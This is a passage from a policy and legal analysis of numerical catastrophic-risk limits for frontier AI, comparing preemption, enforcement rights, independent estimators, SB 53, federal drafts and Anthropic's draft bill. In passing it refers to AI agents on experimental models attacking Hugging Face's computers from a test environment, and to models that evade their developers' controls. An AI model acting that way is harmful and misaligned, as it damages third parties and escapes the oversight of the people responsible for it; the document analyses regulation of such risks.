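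Critics have a strong reply about the two laws that California used, because both protect conduct that the legislature has authorized. In Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999), the state's highest court held that nobody can use the unfair competition law to attack conduct that legislation clearly permits. California's Civil Code also says that something done under the express authority of a statute isn't a nuisance. SB 53 didn't authorize the Hugging Face attack merely by leaving it off the list of reportable incidents. But a statute that approved a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 might authorize the activity that created the risk.

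The scope of that argument depends on what the legislature had approved. A limit on events that kill 1,000 people doesn't clearly permit a smaller attack on another company's computers. It certainly doesn't permit a developer to mislead the public about its safeguards, which is a large part of California's case. An approved limit therefore threatens later claims more if it covers AI risk in general than if it covers only the worst disasters.

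### Who chooses the number

A government that wants to set a limit depends on developers for most of the evidence about what level of safety is achievable, and critics fear this will produce a lenient limit. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations are already pushing risk thresholds toward leniency. They describe how talk of an arms race makes delay look more dangerous than an unreliable system, especially in military uses.

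Khlaaf and Myers West call part of this process "safety revisionism", in which AI specialists replace the established terms and methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones. A military system that would fail an older safety standard could then pass a new one written for AI. They show how pressure for weak thresholds works, but not that a government has approved a weak numerical limit for frontier AI.

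Nuclear regulation, which they treat as a model, also faced this pressure. The Third Circuit quotes the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 explanation that its radiation standards were "practical from the standpoint of licensees". In 1960 the commission wrote that it would have used lower limits if it had considered them practical. It added that considerably higher limits wouldn't have been excessively hazardous, so the passage doesn't prove that the limits were unsafe. But the public limit stayed at 0.5 rem a year until a 1991 revision cut it to 0.1. Under the Three Mile Island ruling, anyone harmed by a lawful release in 1979 would have had no negligence claim, even though regulators later tightened the limit.

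Companies have also shaped AI law in California. OpenAI and eight of the state's members of Congress opposed SB 1047. OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53, the law Newsom eventually signed, which had no mandatory outside audits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen that law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

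A large company can benefit from strict rules as well as lenient ones. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could become a "moat" against smaller competitors if they eventually applied to more companies. He also thought the protections might be necessary. A risk limit could have the same effect if producing an acceptable estimate cost a small developer as much as a large one. Officials looking for industry influence therefore have to examine the cost of proving compliance as well as the limit itself.

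Supporters reply that developers have even more influence when there is no approved limit, because SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis, doesn't prescribe particular standards. Companies can also weaken their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, has warned that many of them are quietly abandoning safety commitments, KQED reports. A federal agency that sets a binding limit normally has to publish a proposal, accept comments and give reasons that a court can review. Companies can still dominate that process, but their opponents can see the proposal and challenge it.

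That reply holds only if an official number does no more harm than a private one. Suppose the industry persuades a regulator to approve a limit of 1 in 1,000, when developers could have reached 1 in 10,000 at modest cost. Under the ordinary negligence rule, a jury could still find a developer whose risk was 1 in 2,000 careless for not spending the money to lower it. Under the Three Mile Island rule, that developer would have met its full duty, and the families would be worse off than if the government had never approved a number.

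## The drafting choices that decide the outcome

The provisions around a risk limit would do more than the number itself to determine how accountable a developer is, though the number would get most of the attention. Congress could pass two laws with the same limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, one making the developer answer to regulators, courts and the public, and the other making it answer only to a single agency that never has to publish what it knows.

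### Who must obey the limit, and who can enforce it

If the government published the limit only as guidance, a company that exceeded it wouldn't be breaking the law, so a regulator couldn't fine the company and a family suing it couldn't rely on negligence per se. The family could still show the jury the limit, but it would carry no more weight than a voluntary engineering standard.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders in September with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations to ask for binding government standards. They argued that voluntary transparency will keep falling short because companies decide how much to disclose. They cited that summer's AI incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. This evidence shows that voluntary commitments have failed, but not how well a binding rule would have worked.

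A binding limit still needs someone to enforce it. If only a regulator can sue, the limit has little effect when the regulator is short of staff, or when it approved the model and doesn't want to admit a mistake. Lawmakers can also let private people sue, for damages after an injury or for a court order before one. Court orders matter more for catastrophes, because a company that goes bankrupt after causing 2,000 deaths can't pay the damages in full.

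But Congress can't create that right just by writing "any person may sue". In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that people can't sue in federal court over a violation of a statute unless it caused them concrete harm. Someone who wants an order to prevent a future harm must face an imminent and substantial risk, and one person's share of a global AI risk, about 1 in 80 billion a year, is far below that. A more promising approach is to let state attorneys general enforce the federal limit, as some consumer laws do, though companies would probably contest their right to sue too. Damages suits don't have this problem, because the claimants have already been injured. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft from October 2026 that would make such suits against AI developers easier.

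Congress could preempt state safety rules, such as SB 53's reporting duties, and leave injury claims alone, or it could preempt both. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute article about Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must override state ones because a patchwork is costly and confusing. That is a reasonable objection to 50 sets of reporting duties, but it has less force against injury claims, which most industries already face in every state.

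Lawmakers who want to keep those claims need more than a standard savings clause, because Honda won the airbag case even though the statute had one. A safer clause would list the claims that survive and state that meeting the limit does not by itself prove due care.

Penalties decide whether a company has a financial reason to comply. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million in about ten minutes. Suppose that holding back a model for three months would cost this developer $2 billion in profit, and that it estimates a 1 in 4 chance of being caught if it doesn't. The penalty would have to exceed $8 billion to make the violation unprofitable on average. Even a fine of 3% of worldwide revenue, the EU AI Act's usual maximum for general-purpose models, would be only $1.5 billion. An order to withdraw the model would work better because it takes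 away the violation's future profits, however large they are.

### Who makes the estimate, and who sees it

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the estimator comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were typically higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had some readings measured again. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

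The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone. An AI regulator would also find the repeat measurements hard to copy, because nobody can measure a catastrophe's probability a second time the way an inspector can resample a chimney. The regulator could still recheck parts of the estimate, such as how often a safeguard fails, and developers have the most room to skew the result in those parts.

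A shortage of assessors is a more immediate problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the main requirements of a federal proposal depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. It expects developing them to take several years. A law that required independent estimates from its first day might therefore halt all releases or license assessors who can't do the job. Lawmakers could instead start with the developer's estimate and have the regulator choose reviewers to challenge it.

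There is also some evidence that publication works, again from water regulation. US water utilities must send customers a yearly report that compares the contaminants in their water with the legal limits. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied utilities in Massachusetts and found that the larger ones, which had to mail the report to each customer, cut their violations by 30 to 44% as a result. The study wasn't a randomized trial, and water customers know that they are exposed, which may not be true of people put at risk by an AI system. But it tested the combination that an AI limit would need, a published limit alongside a published measurement to compare with it.

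The choice of statistic and the burden of proof are closely connected. In the earlier example, a regulator that had to prove the true risk was more likely than not above the limit would lose, because the chance of that was only 1 in 5. If the developer instead had to prove that the risk was below the limit, it would meet the same test, because the chance of that was 4 in 5. Shifting the burden changes the result only if the law also demands more certainty. If the developer had to be 95% sure, the 95th percentile of its risk estimate would have to be below the limit. In the example it was 1 in 1,000, which was ten times the limit, so the developer would fail.

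The burden of proof matters more when evidence is missing, as it was for GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. A rule that presumed the model was autonomous until a test showed otherwise would have given OpenAI a reason to build that test.

### What the limit covers, and for how long

A developer might sell four models, each with an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 a year. Each would pass a limit of 1 in 10,000 per model. If their risks add up, the total is 1 in 5,000, twice what the same limit would allow if it applied to the whole company. But if the same attackers would be equally willing to use any of the four, the total could be little more than 1 in 20,000. A limit on the whole company therefore requires one estimate for all its models together, because adding separate estimates can overstate the risk.

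The law also has to specify when the limit starts to apply. A limit that applies only at release doesn't cover models that a company is still testing or uses only for its own research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models in a test environment, so a limit at release would have come too late.

A limit alone would also let a developer whose risk is 1 in 20,000 refuse a cheap improvement. In the earlier example, a filter costing $200,000 a year would have prevented an expected $500,000 of harm. An ALARP duty would let the regulator order the filter before anyone died. It would usually also require developers to spend more than the value of the harm prevented, and under British practice an operator may have to spend several times that value. If the multiple were three, the developer would have to install the filter at any cost up to $1.5 million a year. The judges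 in the Three Mile Island litigation feared that juries would apply such a duty differently at every plant. Lawmakers could address that concern by having the regulator specify in writing, beforehand, what is reasonable.

Limits tend to outlast the knowledge behind them, as the public radiation limit did until 1991. An expiry date can force a review, but its effect depends on what expires. Developers gain by blocking renewal if the whole law lapses after three years, but they have an incentive to ask for a review if only their legal protection lapses and the duty stays. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft in Congress put a time limit on preemption, which creates that incentive. Under a milder provision in SB 53, California's technology department recommends updates each year to the definitions of the models and companies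 the law covers.

### One disaster under two statutes

Two hypothetical federal statutes set the same risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and apply it to the mean estimate for all of a developer's models. Under Statute A, the regulator assigns an independent estimator, pays it from a levy on the industry and publishes the result. A savings clause preserves state injury claims, and both injured people and state attorneys general can sue over a breach. Under Statute B, the developer makes its own estimate and files it confidentially. Federal law displaces state claims, and only the regulator can enforce the limit.

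An attacker then uses the developer's model to kill 2,000 people. The table shows the result for two pre-release estimates, 5 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000.

| Estimate and stage | Statute A | Statute B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000, before the attack | The regulator or a state attorney general can seek an order, using the published estimate and the release date | Only the regulator can act, using the developer's confidential filing |
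| 5 in 10,000, after the attack | Families can also sue, and must prove causation and their losses | Families have no claim, and the regulator can seek a penalty |
| 1 in 20,000, before the attack | Nobody can act unless the developer misled the estimator | Nobody can act unless the regulator finds a fault in the filing |
| 1 in 20,000, after the attack | Families can sue for negligence, and must prove that the developer skipped a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the deaths | Families have no claim, and the regulator must prove that the estimate was wrong when the developer made it |

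With the higher estimate, the violation is equally easy to prove under both statutes. Under Statute B, the regulator can prove it with the developer's own figure alone. But if the regulator does nothing, nobody else can step in. An employee who reports the figure to the regulator tells it nothing new, and reporters can't ask about the figure because they haven't seen it.

The result in the table's third column also assumes that a company would file an estimate of 5 in 10,000. Since it couldn't lawfully release the model with that figure, it would have a strong reason to revisit its assumptions. In the weapon example, changing one assumption about the safeguards brought the estimate under the limit. The same model could therefore violate Statute A but comply with Statute B.

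With the lower estimate, families under Statute A can go to court but may well lose. They could prove carelessness by pointing to the $200,000 filter. But the filter would only have halved the risk, so the chance that it would have prevented this disaster is exactly 50%, and they need more than 50%. They would need specific evidence, such as logs showing that the filter would have caught the attacker's questions. Statute A lets them demand those logs, while Statute B lets the developer keep them private unless the regulator or Congress investigates.

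Changing one provision at a time shows what each contributes. If Statute B had a savings clause, families could sue under state law and obtain the secret estimate through the court, but the public would still have learned nothing before the attack. If Statute B kept preemption but made the estimates public, customers and insurers could react early, but the families would still have no claim. If Statute A lost its savings clause but kept the right to sue over a breach, families would still recover when the estimate was 5 in 10,000 but not when it was 1 in 20,000, much as under the Three Mile Island ruling.

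Statute A has drawbacks that Statute B avoids. An outside estimator knows less about the model than the developer does and could block a safe model. Publishing a high estimate might also cause alarm about a risk that later turns out to be tiny. A developer that did everything reasonable could still spend years in court.

### What existing laws and proposals choose

No law or proposal in the table below contains a probability limit. Each still makes several of the choices that would surround one.

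The state laws let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. AEI says the California, New York and Illinois laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that California's SB 53 is partly meant to produce evidence for later policy. A supporter of limits could accept both points and still ask when the evidence will be good enough. New York's RAISE Act is a little stricter than SB 53. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and the maximum penalty is higher, at $3 million for repeat violations.

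The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has the most explicit rule about accepting risk. A company that signs its safety chapter must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on the model's capabilities and optionally on risk estimates. It must leave a safety margin and may not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The company chooses the tiers, so the code requires a limit but doesn't set how strict it must be. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk bind companies either way.

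Federal drafts moved quickly away from preemption during 2026. In July, the FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December 4, none of the three serious bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) displaced stronger state laws.

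All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Approval of its individual product protected Medtronic in the catheter case, but the federal law in that case also had a clause that barred differing state requirements. If Congress later added such a clause to a licensing law, the legal position of injured people would change completely.

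The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Statute A. Models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. An agency with the power to set safety standards could presumably write a risk limit into them. According to Hashim, the main weakness is that most of the measures would not start for 18 months, though the power to issue emergency stop orders would begin almost at once.

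The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that frontier developers have until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported in September that minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

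*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a federal proposal from November 2026, would give agencies six months to sort models into hazard levels and set required safeguards for each. It cites the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, which rank a facility by how far the consequences of an accident could spread, with little regard for how likely the accident is. An AI version would require specific safeguards rather than set a maximum probability of an accident, so a violation would be easier to prove than a breach of a risk limit. The framework asserts that courts face more uncertainty about liability when no standards exist, which is the main claim supporters make for risk limits, but it cites no cases.

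| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who decides what is too dangerous | Who checks | Enforcement and other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | The developer, in its framework | The developer and any assessors it uses | State penalties up to $1 million; other state laws still apply |
| New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | The developer, in its framework | State officials receive incident reports | State enforcement |
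| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer, using measurable tiers | The developer, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | Fines for breaching the AI Act itself |
| Anthropic's draft | Given to lawmakers | Congress defines the harm but no probability | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A judge can suspend a model; some state rules would fall |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | Government can block models; stronger state laws stay |
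| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The regulator, when it approves a release | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval; stronger state laws stay |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Penalties, blocking and liability; stronger state laws stay |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Mostly the companies | Auditors whom the companies hire | Nothing binding |
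| Hazard-scale framework | Proposed | Federal agencies, through hazard levels | Federal examiners inside companies | Liability for concealing or recklessly ignoring risks in defense AI |

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had given US lawmakers a confidential draft bill (summarized in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Under the draft, the government could try to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of a catastrophe, which means either damage above $1 billion or at least 51 people dead or badly hurt. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

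Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models periodically. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other federal department could suspend a model under the framework. The bill would also override some state rules on public disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluations.

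Critics called the proposal autocratic and accused technology companies of dictating an acceptable body count. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, similarly opens by asking how many people must face death or serious injury before AI counts as a catastrophic threat. Both misread the threshold a little, because the draft wouldn't permit a developer to kill 50 people. The families of 40 victims might still have a claim, since the state rules that the draft reportedly displaces cover disclosure and evaluation. But the critics are right that the government couldn't use this procedure to stop a model that was likely to kill 40 people.

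The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the number 50. It describes how soon a harm may come but not how likely it is. A model with a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a pandemic would be a hundred times over a limit of 1 in 10,000, yet the developer could tell the judge that nothing was about to happen. The timing of the reports makes this worse, because an evaluator that noticed a danger on the first day of a six-week assessment could wait more than six weeks before telling anyone in government.

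The draft also has advantages. It would make outside evaluation compulsory, which SB 53 doesn't, and a company could rely on a judge to stop an official from shutting down a model for political reasons. People who share Londono's dislike of a patchwork would welcome one set of federal reporting rules in place of several state ones. But the high threshold for emergency shutdowns would be easier to defend if another rule governed ordinary risk. None of the reported terms does that, so the emergency threshold could become the only federal line between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

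The draft sensibly bars paying evaluators fees that depend on the result, but it leaves the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed. An evaluator that wants next year's contract has a reason to please the developer even if this year's fee is fixed. Assigning evaluators at random would deal with this better and need not cost developers more.

### How strong the evidence is for each choice

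The table ranks the drafting choices from the best supported by evidence to the least. For some choices, courts or researchers have seen what happens when only that provision, or a small group of provisions, changes. Others are supported only by arithmetic, which can prove that a choice matters but can't show how companies would respond to it.

| Choice | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
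| Savings clause or preemption | Court decisions in which federal law ended claims or let them proceed | Judges can read similar clauses differently |
| Who chooses and pays the estimator | The randomized experiment in Gujarat | Pollution can be measured again, unlike catastrophic risk |
| Binding law or guidance | Negligence per se for laws but not for voluntary standards | Says more about lawsuits than about prevention |
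| Who may sue | Citizen suits over water, including Laidlaw | Few people could show a concrete injury from AI risk alone |
| Publication of estimates | The study of Massachusetts water utilities | Customers could understand and check the figures |
| Which statistic counts | Arithmetic: the same estimate passes on its median and fails on its mean | No AI regulator has tried any of them |
| One model or all models | Arithmetic: four models can pass separately and fail together | The total depends on how far their risks overlap |
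| Burden of proof | The missing autonomy test in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute | One dispute, which no court decided |
| Penalties compared with revenue | Arithmetic about profits and the chance of detection | Companies also fear bad publicity and court orders |
| Further reasonable reductions | Long British use, and the Three Mile Island ruling on what happens without the duty | Neither shows how many accidents the duty prevents |
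| Expiry or review | The radiation limit that stayed in place until 1991 | A single example |

Choices low in this ranking can still be important. The choice of statistic can change the permitted median by a factor of 100, more than most arguments over the number itself would. Lawmakers can also settle it easily, in one sentence, before they know which developers it will hurt. Preemption is much harder to settle because the companies already know what it is worth to them.

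The top two choices also protect against different failures. Independent estimators make it more likely that a dangerous model fails the test, and a savings clause preserves a legal remedy for people harmed by a dangerous model that passes. If lawmakers can get only one at first, the shortage of qualified assessors favors the savings clause, which works from the day the law takes effect and needs no new institution. But the clause can prevent a disaster only by making the developer fear being sued, and that fear is weakest for the largest disasters, which would bankrupt the company anyway.
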